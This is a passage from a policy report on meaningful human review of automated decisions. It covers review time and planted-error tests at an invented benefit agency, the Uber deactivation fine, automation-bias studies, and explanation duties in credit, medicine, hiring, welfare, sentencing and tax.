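| Hears appeals | Errors that people notice and challenge | Errors affecting people who don't appeal | 400 hours for 200 appeals at two hours each |

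It is safer to select cases for officers to review by what could happen to the person, regardless of the model's confidence. Sending officers only the uncertain cases saves the most time, but a wrong fact can move a claim well away from the threshold. With a threshold of 0.40, the agency might send officers only claims with a probability between 0.35 and 0.45. No officer would then have seen the file of the claimant, who scored 0.55 because the agency had compared her pay for two different months.

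If officers see only the cases that could go against someone, nobody notices when the agency underpays a claimant whose case it didn't flag. A random sample of all decisions can find such cases. A sample of 300 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one example of a fault that affects 1 per cent of decisions, although the reviewer still has to recognise it.

People can appeal a decision only if they know they have that option. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) mentions a survey by the Dutch data protection authority in which nearly two in five residents did not know they had a right to human intervention in automated decisions.

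For decisions that can stop someone's income, the minister should approve the threshold, an officer should judge each case before the claimant loses anything, and a different officer should hear any appeal. A person must also decide wherever the law leaves room for judgment. For example, the formula counts late reports but has no input for whether the claimant had a good reason, such as a stay in hospital.

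### What makes involvement meaningful

UK law treats a decision as solely automated if it lacks "meaningful human involvement". The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, explains this phrase in its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), dated 31 March 2026. The consultation has closed, and the ICO plans to publish the final version in winter 2026. On 13 November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed its guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming.

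Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, one of the postponed rules, sets similar conditions for high-risk systems.

| Condition | Draft guidance from the ICO | AI Act, Article 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | The reviewer has the discretion and authority to alter the decision | She can disregard, override or reverse the output, and stop the system |
| Competence | Her training lets her understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks | She understands what the system can and can't do, and knows about automation bias |
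| Information | She takes into account the data and factors behind the decision | She can interpret the output correctly |
| Time | No minimum | No minimum |
| Review before effect | Always | Only for remote biometric identification, where two people must normally confirm a match |

Article 14 is mainly about designing the system so that a person can oversee it. The ICO asks whether someone actually oversaw each decision. It therefore rejects spot checks, because no person is involved in the decisions outside the sample. It also does not count designing the system or typing in the data as human involvement. The organisation should record how the reviewer took part.

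Neither text sets a minimum review time, so an agency has to set one itself. A reviewer can't use her authority or training on a file she has no time to open. The agency should also make disagreeing with the system as easy as agreeing. An officer who can confirm a flag with one click but needs a manager's signature to clear it has less authority in practice than she formally has.

The reviewer also needs something to compare the output with. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) summarises earlier advice that reviewers should see information the system did not consider, because otherwise they tend to accept its output. In hiring, the software might count years of experience while a person assesses skills that don't fit on a form. The benefit agency's officer would need the claimant's letters and notes of her telephone calls.

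People who review an automated decision after a complaint need similar powers, but their review does not make the original decision a human one. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) calls this review "human intervention", to distinguish it from human involvement in the original decision. The ICO advises organisations to monitor the results of these reviews, since frequent reversals may indicate a fault in the system.

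### Uber's deactivated drivers

On 21 August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority announced a fine of 824,990,000 euros against Uber for decisions about drivers between 2018 and 2022. *When the Algorithm Fires You* (Paganini, 2026) quotes the authority's statement. Uber's software tracked driving behaviour and customer ratings. When it flagged suspected fraud or low ratings, it temporarily deactivated the driver's account, and if the ratings stayed low, it made the deactivation permanent. Drivers lost their income from Uber while their accounts were inactive. The authority found that "there was no human assessment here", and that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions.

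The French regulator, CNIL, had received the original complaint, filed on behalf of more than 170 drivers, and worked with the Dutch authority on the case. Its announcement, *Automated decisions* (2026), refers to a "complete absence of human intervention in the decision-making process".

Uber disputes this and has appealed. According to *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* (Sterling, 2026), the company said its policies include human reviews and a way to challenge suspensions, and that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and never became permanent without human review. It also denied ever automating permanent deactivations, which contradicts the authority's finding about low ratings. Uber called the fine disproportionate, partly because it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021.

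Uber's account of the permanent deactivations would not justify the temporary ones, even if a court accepted it. A suspended driver loses fares even if a reviewer lifts the suspension a few days later. According to PPC Land, Monique Verdier, the authority's deputy chair, said, "These decisions should have been looked at first by a human being." The invented agency would have the same problem if it stopped payments automatically and had an officer review each suspension a week later.

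The authority in the Uber case found no review at all, so the case does not show how much review is enough. The British regulator, the ICO, has examined a harder situation in recruitment, where a person is present but does little. Most of the employers it contacted thought their software only supported decisions, but the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports evidence that they were using it to make solely automated ones. In one case study, the software marks each candidate red, amber or green. The manager's training says to review everyone, but he studies the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated, even though he clicked the button. The green candidates may well have received a human decision.

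UK employers may choose between involving a person properly in every decision and applying the legal safeguards for automated ones. *Humans in the lead* (2026), LOTI's legal report on human review, points out that automated decisions must comply with equality and administrative law as well as data protection law. EU law may become more permissive too. According to PPC Land, the European Commission's proposed changes to the GDPR would let organisations rely on automation alone in permitted cases, even if a person could have made the decision.

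### How often reviewers follow a wrong output

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's output despite other evidence against it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) measured it by asking people to identify something, showing them advice from an AI system, and letting them change their answers. The researchers counted how often people dropped their own answer for incorrect advice. The rate was 9.0 per cent among members of the public (143 instances) and 3.9 per cent among cadets at the US military academy at West Point (20 instances). The cadets differ from the public in many ways, so the gap doesn't prove that training helps. The experiment also did not measure errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the system did not flag it. At the benefit agency, these would include every mistake in a claim the model never flagged.

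The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra work, or if they had a favourable view of AI. This is a reason not to require officers to write a long explanation to clear a flag if they can confirm one by choosing from a menu.

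Laboratory studies may exaggerate the problem for trained staff. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine of the studies it collected and none in four others. Five of the nine had recruited workers from an online marketplace for small paid tasks, who had little reason to think hard about whether a stranger would reoffend. The four studies that found no bias all used experts on tasks that suited their work. The bias was much weaker in the studies that did find it among experts on realistic tasks. Benefit officers are somewhere between the marketplace workers and the experts, because they know the work but also have a queue of cases to clear.

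Evidence from a real workplace is more encouraging. A software fault at a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave staff some wrong risk scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reported that staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. Staff had heard the call and could look up the family's records, so they didn't depend on the score.

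But expertise does not fully protect people from being misled by AI. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites research from 2020 in which dermatologists became less accurate after seeing an AI system's wrong answer. It also describes an experiment by Green and Chen (2019) on decisions about defendants awaiting trial. In some conditions, showing people a risk score widened the racial disparity in their decisions.

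### Whether explanations help the reviewer

The newest experiment, *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), suggests that explanations about fairness lead to fairer decisions. Participants made parole decisions with recommendations from an AI system, in cases that varied the prisoner's race and sex and the system's bias. Making decisions fairer is different from finding the mistake in one file. The study measured automation bias by how often participants agreed with the system, but a high rate could mean either that they followed it blindly or that it was usually right.

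Explanations can even make mistakes harder to notice. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had about 3,800 people estimate apartment prices with help from a model. Those who saw a short, readable formula were better at predicting the model's output but worse at spotting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. A readable formula is still useful to claimants and auditors, but an agency should not assume that it makes officers more alert.

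In the claimant's case, the officer's screen displayed "Income mismatch: yes", which faithfully explained her score but was wrong about her income. An explanation of the model repeats any wrong facts the model received, so the officer needs to see where those facts came from. A better screen would show 1,150 euros for May next to 1,310 euros from a tax file dated 20 May, with a warning that the month was missing.

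Asking people for their own answer before showing them the AI's advice can help too. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this and other designs that made people think before relying on an AI system. In an experiment with 199 participants, these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than simple explanations did, but participants liked the most effective designs least. An agency could ask officers to record their view of the evidence before the score appears, and should expect some complaints about the extra step.

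### Twenty minutes or three

Suppose the invented agency raises its threshold a little, so that the model flags 12 per cent of the 40,000 claims instead of the earlier 5,500 claims:

0.12 × 40,000 = 4,800 reviews a year

4,800 × 20 minutes = 96,000 minutes = 1,600 hours

4,800 × 3 minutes = 14,400 minutes = 240 hours

If an officer has about 1,500 hours a year for casework, the longer review needs slightly more than one full-time officer, and the shorter one takes about eight weeks of one officer's time.

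In three minutes, an officer can read the screen, confirm that the claim belongs to the right person and choose a standard reason. She might notice a duplicate claim or an obvious typing error. She doesn't have time to open the tax file, work out which month it covers and look for a letter about a hospital stay. Officer 118 spent six minutes on the claimant's file and still missed the false mismatch, partly because of the poor screen.

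Twenty minutes might allow for:

- three minutes to read the claim form and its history
- six minutes to open the source of each input and compare amounts, periods and dates
- five minutes to look through letters and call notes for an explanation
- two minutes to check what the benefit rules allow
- four minutes to write a reason specific to the case

This still leaves no time to return to the file when payslips arrive. If half the claims need another 15 minutes for that, the agency will need 600 more hours.

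The longer review takes 1,360 more hours a year than the shorter one, which costs 54,400 euros at an assumed 40 euros an hour, or about 11 euros per flagged claim. An agency that can't afford this could flag fewer claims. At the earlier threshold of 0.60, it would flag 2,400 claims, and 20-minute reviews would take 800 hours.

The agency could also let officers clear a flag after three minutes but require the full 20 minutes before they suspend or reduce a payment. If officers cleared 1,800 flags quickly and spent a further 20 minutes on each of the other 3,000, the total would be 1,240 hours. Some officers would clear doubtful claims to save themselves work, so the agency would miss some overpayments. But officers could no longer suspend or reduce someone's payment after a rushed review.

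The workload also varies from day to day. The agency averages about 20 flags per working day, which one officer can nearly handle, but if a new tax file produces 100 flags in a morning, reviewing them will take 33 hours. Payments should therefore continue until an officer has finished with the claim, so that a backlog delays the agency's work but doesn't leave claimants without money.

### Signs that review has become a formality

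Managers usually look first at the override rate, the share of cases in which officers reject the system's output, but it means little until the agency compares it with an independent estimate of how often the system is wrong. At the invented agency, a rate near zero would be alarming, because roughly 2,000 of the 4,800 flagged claims contain no error and officers who do their job should clear many of them. For a system that is wrong in only one case in 500, however, a rate of 0.2 per cent could be perfect. A higher rate may also mislead, because officers could be rejecting correct outputs and accepting wrong ones. If managers set a target for overrides, officers will meet it whether or not the system is wrong that often.

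Decisions made in seconds are another warning sign, especially when they go against the claimant. But an officer can properly clear a duplicate claim in ten seconds, and she may have studied a file on paper before opening it on screen. A long review may only mean that she left the file open during lunch. Checking whether she opened the documents her reason relies on is more informative. If she wrote that the bank statements show undeclared income but never opened them, the agency has a problem even if the file was on her screen for half an hour.

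Identical reasons may mean that officers are copying and pasting, but they may also be appropriate, since many claims fail for the same reason and standard wording helps the agency treat people alike. Varied wording proves little now that a language model can write a new paragraph for every file. An auditor can instead check whether a reason would still be true in another claimant's file. Officer 118's reason, "Late reports, and income does not match tax data", would fit hundreds of files, unlike one that gave the two income amounts and the month.

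### A test with planted errors

A more direct way to find out whether officers catch mistakes is to give them some. Airports do this by inserting images of weapons into X-ray pictures of real luggage and recording whether screeners notice. The invented agency could run a similar test:

1. Staff outside the review team choose 200 closed claims whose correct result is known, and replace the names and other identifying details.
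2. In 100 of them, they plant an error that makes the flag wrong. They might use a tax figure for the wrong month, a late report from someone else's file, or a hospital letter that the model can't take into account. The other 100 have correct flags.
3. They add the files to the normal queue over a year, with nothing to distinguish them. The software blocks any payment change or letter that results.
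4. They count how many wrong flags the officers reject and how many correct flags they reject by mistake.

The correct flags are necessary because an officer who rejected everything would catch every planted error. Spreading the files out also matters, because officers who constantly see errors will look harder than usual. The 200 files would make up about 4 per cent of the queue and take 67 hours to review.

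Suppose officers reject 62 of the 100 wrong flags and 8 of the 100 correct ones. With a sample of this size, the true detection rate is probably between 52 and 71 per cent. To find out whether the score is part of the problem, the agency can give the same files to other officers without the score. If they catch 80 of the planted errors, seeing the score is probably making officers less careful. If they also catch about 62, the cause is more likely a lack of time, training or information.

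The agency should break down the results by type of error. Officers might find nearly every misplaced document but almost no wrong dates, which would suggest a fault in the screen. The agency should tell staff beforehand that it runs such tests, but not when, and should not use the results to rank individuals. An officer who sees only five planted files a year could do badly by chance. Staff who fear punishment may also spend their time trying to recognise test files.

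### Whether requiring a person can make things worse

Ben Green, one of the researchers behind the 2019 experiment, argues that requiring human oversight can make a doubtful system easier to approve. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. When critics object that a system makes mistakes, the agency can reply that an officer checks every case, and the system goes ahead even though the officer catches few of the mistakes.

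The officer may also take the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. If the agency gives an officer three minutes per file and she signs a wrongful suspension, investigators may blame her because she signed it and overlook the people who set her workload.

Defenders of human oversight reply that people can handle unusual cases and bring ethical considerations to a decision. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) presented this argument to workshop participants, along with the objection that people struggle to spot errors in systems good enough to use, because those errors are rare. The Allegheny staff's resistance to wrong scores is good evidence for the defenders. Removing the requirement might also leave claimants worse off, since an agency could keep the same doubtful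 system and save the officer's salary.

Green is right to criticize rules that require a person to oversee an algorithm but never check what the oversight achieves. He wants agencies, before they adopt an algorithm, to justify using it, produce evidence that the planned oversight works, and go through public review. He doesn't propose removing the person, and his criticism doesn't imply that agencies should.

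The planted-error test can supply part of that evidence. If officers catch 62 per cent of wrong flags, about 760 of the roughly 2,000 people flagged despite correct claims could still lose money each year. An assurance that an officer reviews every case does not show how often the agency is wrong, so the minister should see this figure before approving the system, and should refuse if it is too high.

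## How requirements differ between sectors

Some differences between sectors have practical reasons. The invented benefit agency can keep paying a claimant while an officer spends 20 minutes on her file, but a doctor treating a suspected stroke can't wait that long, and an employer with 500 applicants for one job won't spend that long on each. Other differences exist because lawmakers dealt with each sector separately, often long before anyone used AI there. The sectors can be compared on four questions: who may demand an explanation, what it must contain, what record the organisation keeps, and where a person must decide.

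### Credit refusals in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, when Congress added this duty to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Congress had passed the Act in 1974, when many lenders turned women down because of their sex or marital status. A lender must tell an applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. Whether a person or a model made the decision, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them.

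The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on this duty, *Comment for 1002.9*, says that the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually scored. The lender can't leave out a principal reason, such as the age of the applicant's car, because it looks odd. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can list "length of residence" without adding that she had moved too recently. The Court of Justice of the European Union required more than this in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

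The commentary also lets lenders choose how to select the reasons. A lender may compare the applicant with people who only just passed, or with all applicants. Suppose an invented lender requires 80 points and an applicant has 60:

| | Her points | Average of applicants who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit history | 20 | 30 | 32 |
| Use of existing credit | 30 | 34 | 48 |
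| Time in current job | 10 | 16 | 20 |
| Total | 60 | 80 | 100 |

If the notice gives two reasons, it would list credit history and time in her job under the first comparison, and use of existing credit and credit history under the second. Both notices would be lawful, and she couldn't tell which comparison the lender had used.

Under CFPB's *§ 1002.12 Record retention*, the lender must keep the application, the information it used and the notice for 25 months, or usually 12 for business credit. A lender that decides entirely by computer needs to keep only the information it entered. The rule doesn't mention the model version, so a lender could comply and still be unable to reproduce the decision. The rule also doesn't require a person to take part in the decision.

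Lenders must still give reasons for their decisions, but federal regulators have withdrawn much of the guidance supporting that duty in the past two years. In 2022 the CFPB told lenders that using a complex algorithm did not excuse them from giving specific reasons. It withdrew that statement on 12 May 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). A later circular warned lenders against picking the nearest reason on the bureau's sample form when it wasn't the real one. Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules* (2025) lists that circular as withdrawn too. Giving a false reason is still unlawful because the duty comes from the statute and the regulation.

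A rule that took effect on 21 July 2026 makes it harder for applicants to use the reasons for a refusal to claim discrimination. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, it removes the "effects test", under which a neutral-looking policy could count as discrimination because it hit one group harder. None of the three changes Cooley lists concerns the refusal notice. But if an applicant learns that length of residence counted against her and suspects that this factor mostly excludes recent immigrants, the unequal effect alone no longer gives her a case under the new rule. The consumer law group NCLC condemns the change in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, and Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* notes that courts may not accept the CFPB's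 reading of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

### What bank supervisors expect

Bank supervisors have separate guidance on *model risk*, the danger that a bank loses money by relying on a faulty model. Three federal agencies rewrote it on 17 April 2026. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, describes good practice: independent experts challenge each important model, staff compare its predictions with what happened, and the bank examines suppliers' models even when it can't see the code. For models whose theory is hard to assess, the guidance suggests measures of interpretability or comparisons with other models.

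This helps an applicant only indirectly, because the guidance is about financial harm, mainly to the bank. The bank records a loss when a borrower defaults, but it never finds out when it has refused someone who would have repaid.

The guidance is also weaker than what it replaced. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, withdraws the 2011 guidance and a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring. It says that supervisors will not criticize banks for failing to comply with the new guidance, which is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The new guidance does not cover generative AI or AI agents.

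The OCC partly filled that gap on 4 November with *Super Intelligence* (2026), which takes its title from the US administration's new name for AI. The accompanying framework for bank examiners (OCC, 2026) suggests that controls could be stricter where a failure would have more serious consequences, however simple the technology. A basic program that can move money might therefore need more oversight than an advanced one that drafts internal memos. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists explainability among the factors a bank may consider when it grades a use, and notes that the framework creates no enforceable requirements.

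Better Markets, a group that campaigns for tougher financial regulation, says the framework ignores the risk that AI will reject creditworthy people without a clear reason. According to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026), the group wants a guaranteed explanation for every adverse credit decision made with AI, and independent audits of lending models. Existing law already largely requires the explanations. The audits would add a safeguard, because an applicant can't tell whether the factors in her notice are the ones that lowered her score.

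### Medical recommendations

In American health care, the explanation goes to the clinician. Software that helps to diagnose or treat patients is normally a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates, but Congress exempted some software that advises professionals. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) introduces the agency's current reading of the exemption. The version in force dates from 29 January 2026, and Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) is a transcript of it. Software escapes device regulation only if it meets four conditions:

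- It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as heart traces.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as test results or treatment guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on it.

To meet the last condition, the FDA recommends that the developer describe in plain language whom the software is for, which inputs it needs, how it works, what data it is based on and how well it performed in clinical studies. The output should include relevant facts about the patient and show which values are missing or unexpected. The FDA expects this background even when the algorithm is complex or secret. A doctor could then notice, for example, that the studies included hardly anyone over 80, or that the software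 had no recent kidney test for her patient.

Software for urgent decisions fails the condition, because the doctor has no time for a review. The FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against a program that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble from ordinary facts such as weight, smoking and blood pressure, but it does intend to regulate the same program if it predicts an event within the next 24 hours. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that the FDA's 2022 version had treated urgency under the third condition. Moving it to a different condition changed little in practice, and the FDA still hasn't defined which decisions are time-critical.

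American law thus lets developers either explain their software's recommendations or have it regulated as a medical device. A company that can't show the basis for its recommendations may still sell the software as a device, but for riskier devices it must first give the FDA evidence of safety and effectiveness. The weakness is that the exemption depends on whether the developer intends doctors to be able to review that basis. A doctor with 30 patients to see may never open the explanation, and the guidance mentions user testing only as something developers may need "in some cases".

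The exemption gives patients no right to an explanation. A patient depends on what her doctor tells her when asking for her consent, and on her right to see her medical record. That record may not show what the software advised, because the FDA's test doesn't require a log of each recommendation.

### Medical notes in Ontario

An *AI scribe* drafts the doctor's notes from the audio of a consultation. It makes no recommendations, but the next doctor may rely on those notes, much as a benefit officer relies on a summary of a file.

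The Canadian province of Ontario approved 20 suppliers of AI scribes. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examined how the province chose them. Each supplier had received the same two recordings of simulated consultations, and medical professionals had assessed the resulting notes. All 20 systems made mistakes. Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed. Nine made things up, such as that the doctor had found no masses, when nobody in the recording had discussed masses. Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one test.

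Accuracy counted for only 4 per cent of the score, while a presence in Ontario counted for 30 per cent. A bidder needed 371 of 530 points and could have reached 437 with zero for accuracy (20 points), bias controls (10) and system security (63). The suppliers also produced the notes on their own premises, so nobody could check that they had run each recording only once or left the results unedited.

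Two recordings are too few to estimate how often the scribes make mistakes in real consultations, but they show that a doctor has to check the notes. Ontario's guidelines told doctors to do this, but the systems didn't require them to confirm that they had. The auditor recommended requiring suppliers to add a confirmation step.

A required sign-off would at least establish who is responsible for the note, but like any confirmation click, it wouldn't prove that the doctor had read it. A better design would show each drug and diagnosis beside the words in the transcript that it came from and have the doctor confirm each one, so she could catch a wrong drug in seconds. But if the software deletes the recording and transcript as soon as she signs, nobody can later find out whether she misspoke or the software transcribed her incorrectly.

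### Job applications

Employers have traditionally not had to explain rejections to job applicants, and most in the United States still don't. New York City has required independent bias audits of some hiring software since 2023, and Illinois has required employers to tell people about their use of AI since January 2026. Neither law gives applicants the right to learn why they were rejected.

In 2024 Colorado passed the first broad American law on high-risk AI, then repealed it before it took effect. The replacement, SB 26-189, starts on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company x.AI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The new law covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions, so an employer can't avoid it merely by having a manager approve the software's choice. It protects both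 job applicants and employees, according to Proskauer's *What Colorado AI Law's Major Rewrite Means for Employers*.

In Colorado, an employer must tell people about the tool beforehand. It must also explain an adverse outcome within 30 days, according to Bright Defense's *Colorado Rewrites Major AI Law Ahead of January 2027 Rollout* (2026). Particle.news' *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law and Replaces 2024 Rules* adds that the explanation must be in plain language, that people can correct their data and get meaningful human review, and that employers must keep records for three years. How much an explanation must contain may depend on rules that the state's attorney general has to adopt by 1 January, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act*.

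Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* describes the new law as substantially narrower than the old one. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* explains that organisations no longer owe a general duty of care or have to assess their systems every year. A rejected applicant will learn more about her own case, but nobody has to look for faults that show up only across many applicants. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to 20,000 dollars per violation, so the applicant can't sue under it if the employer ignores her.

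California has two sets of regulations that cover hiring with AI. The first, in force since October 2025, applies the state's discrimination law to automated hiring tools and requires employers to keep the related data for four years, but it includes no right to an explanation. The second comes from the state's privacy agency, and larger businesses must comply with it from 1 January 2027. It lets people ask about the logic of a system and how the business used its output to decide about them. It applies only when software replaces or substantially replaces human judgment, so it doesn't cover an employer's decision if a manager knows how to interpret the output, considers it along with other information, and has the authority to change the result. The same applicant could therefore be entitled to an explanation in Colorado but not in California.

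In the European Union, the GDPR and Article 86 of the AI Act give rejected job applicants the same rights to an explanation as benefit claimants. The Act's postponed rules on logs and human oversight will also cover hiring systems.

### South Africa's relief grant

South Africa introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in 2020 for adults with little or no income. It now pays 370 rand a month. Millions of people apply, and computers check their applications against government databases and bank records. Under the version of the rules that reached court, applicants were ineligible if their income exceeded 624 rand a month.

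The Institute for Economic Justice (a research organisation) and the campaign group #PayTheGrants challenged the rules. In January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria ruled largely in their favour, relying on the constitutional right to social assistance. The court objected to online-only applications, which excluded people without a phone or data. It also objected to counting almost any money that reached a bank account as income, and to an appeal process that didn't let people submit new evidence.

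Suppose an applicant's brother sends her 700 rand for a funeral. The bank check counts it as income, and the agency refuses her the grant because she has another source of money. The South African constitution gives people a right to written reasons for official decisions that harm their rights. The reason in this case accurately reflects how the system decided, and it tells her what to dispute. But her appeal will fail if the appeal body looks only at the same bank data and won't accept a letter from her brother.

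An agency should therefore design the explanation and the appeal together, so that applicants can prove whatever the letter lets them dispute. The court didn't require an officer to examine every application, which would be slow and expensive at this scale. It would be more realistic to have a person who can weigh new evidence when applicants appeal. The government's appeal against the judgment is still pending. Appeals normally suspend judgments in South Africa, so the ruling may not have changed much for applicants yet.

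### A secret score in sentencing

In 2013 police in Wisconsin arrested Eric Loomis in connection with a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, including fleeing from an officer. Before sentencing, the court received a report with his scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending. The judge mentioned Loomis's high risk when sentencing him to six years in prison. The company behind COMPAS treated the program's weights as a trade secret, so neither Loomis nor the judge could find out how it had calculated the scores.

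In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Loomis argued that the judge's use of a score with secret weights in sentencing him violated his right to due process. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It reasoned that he could check the program's inputs, which were his questionnaire answers and criminal record, and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. But the court ruled that a score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and that the judge must give independent reasons. Reports that contain scores must also carry written warnings, for example that the weights are secret and that some studies suggest the scores treat minority offenders unfairly.

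A defendant who can see the inputs might find a conviction that belongs to someone else, but he still can't challenge the rule that uses them. If the program counted living in a high-crime area against him, he could confirm his address but not object to its use. The warnings help even less, because a judge who reads that a score may be unreliable, but not by how much or in which direction, can't correct for it. Shirley Abrahamson, a member of the court, wrote separately that the court's poor understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem in the case.

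The US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's appeal in 2017, and the ruling still stands in Wisconsin. Some other states have since moved away from secrecy. A 2019 Idaho law covers risk tools used in deciding whether to release people before trial. It opens the data and records behind the tools to public inspection, bars companies from claiming trade secrecy, and lets defendants review the calculations behind their own scores. In 2021 a New Jersey appeal court let a defendant's experts examine the source code of a DNA-matching program under a confidentiality order. Neither change covers sentencing scores in general, but together they make it hard to argue that companies need complete secrecy to supply such software.

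### Tax, border and security work

Authorities explain least when they choose whom to inspect. US tax law lets the government keep its standards for selecting returns secret if disclosure would seriously impair enforcement. The main reason for secrecy is that taxpayers could game the standards. For example, if they knew that claiming over $9,000 in travel costs triggered an audit, some would claim $8,900. Selection also does less harm than a final decision, at least when the inspection is short and the taxpayer later receives an assessment that gives reasons and that she can appeal.

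That argument justifies keeping a system's criteria secret, but rarely justifies hiding that the system exists. In 2025 a British tribunal ordered the tax authority, HMRC, to say whether it used AI to check claims for research tax relief, after HMRC had refused to confirm or deny it.

The CJEU took a middle position in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), on software that screens air passengers' data for signs of terrorism and serious crime. A person must review every match before the authorities act on it. Officials needn't reveal the screening criteria to a passenger before any court case, but she must be able to understand how the screening works well enough to decide whether to go to court. If she does, the court can examine the criteria and the evidence, and so can she unless state security is at stake. The CJEU also ruled out systems that change their own criteria without human review,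 partly because it might be impossible to explain why they produced a match.

When a person can't see the evidence, a judge or inspector with security clearance can do some of the checking for her. An inspector can check whether the system has a legal basis, test it for bias, rerun cases with details changed, and compare the people it selected with those it didn't. Public auditors and inspectorates have examined the systems of Australia's tax office and the Dutch probation service in this way.

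A closed review lacks information that only the affected person has. In the benefit agency's case, a judge with every agency document might still have accepted the false income mismatch, because the claimant had the payslips that disproved it. British courts faced this problem in terrorism cases, where a security-cleared lawyer, called a special advocate, sees the secret evidence but generally can't discuss it with the person she represents. In 2009 the House of Lords held that people under strict control orders must be told enough about the allegations to give the advocate effective instructions.

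An authority can apply the same principle to ordinary enforcement. It may keep its selection criteria secret while it is only deciding whom to check. Before it imposes a penalty, freezes an account or refuses entry, it should disclose the facts it relies on, and a judge should approve any exception. People who are selected repeatedly should also have a remedy. For example, a traveller whom officers stop on every trip, perhaps because she shares a name with a suspect, should be able to ask an inspector to correct the match, even if the inspector can't tell her what caused it.

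### Which differences have good reasons

When a decision must be made quickly, the explanation can reasonably come later. An emergency doctor can act on an alarm and read the basis for it that evening, provided that the system saved it. Urgency doesn't justify leaving out the record, since software can store one in less time than the doctor needs to read the alarm.

The form of an explanation should depend on the recipient's expertise. A doctor can use the results of a clinical study, while most borrowers need to know which fact about them affected the decision and what would have changed it. A borrower's lack of expertise is a poor reason to give a vague explanation such as "length of residence", which is only a few words shorter than a specific one.

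The risk that people will game a model is a good reason to keep it secret in tax work but a weak one in sentencing or medicine. A defendant can't change his previous convictions, and a patient who lowers her blood pressure to improve her risk score has also improved her health. COMPAS does ask some questions that a defendant could answer dishonestly, but its developer kept the model secret mainly for commercial reasons.

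Liability helps explain who receives the information. Patients can sue doctors for negligence, so doctors have a strong interest in seeing the basis for a recommendation before following it. American judges generally can't be sued over their sentences, and they tolerated a score that nobody could explain to them. Liability is a sensible reason to inform the professional who will take the blame, but it doesn't justify leaving out the person who will suffer the harm.

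Whether an organization must give reasons for a decision often depends on the history of its sector. Suppose a company sells a reliability score based on how people pay their bills. An American bank that refuses someone a loan because of a low score must tell her its principal reasons. An employer in most states that rejects her because of the same score may have to give her a copy of the purchased report, but not its reasons. The score is equally likely to be wrong in both cases, and the job may matter more to her than the loan. Congress required lenders to give reasons in the 1970s because of discrimination in lending, but it did not place a similar duty on employers, although they discriminated too.

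A counterfactual explanation, which tells a person what would have changed the result, is harder to give in hiring than in lending. Lenders judge borrowers against a fixed standard, but employers compare applicants with each other, so the explanation depends on who else applied. An employer can still disclose the criteria and the cutoff.

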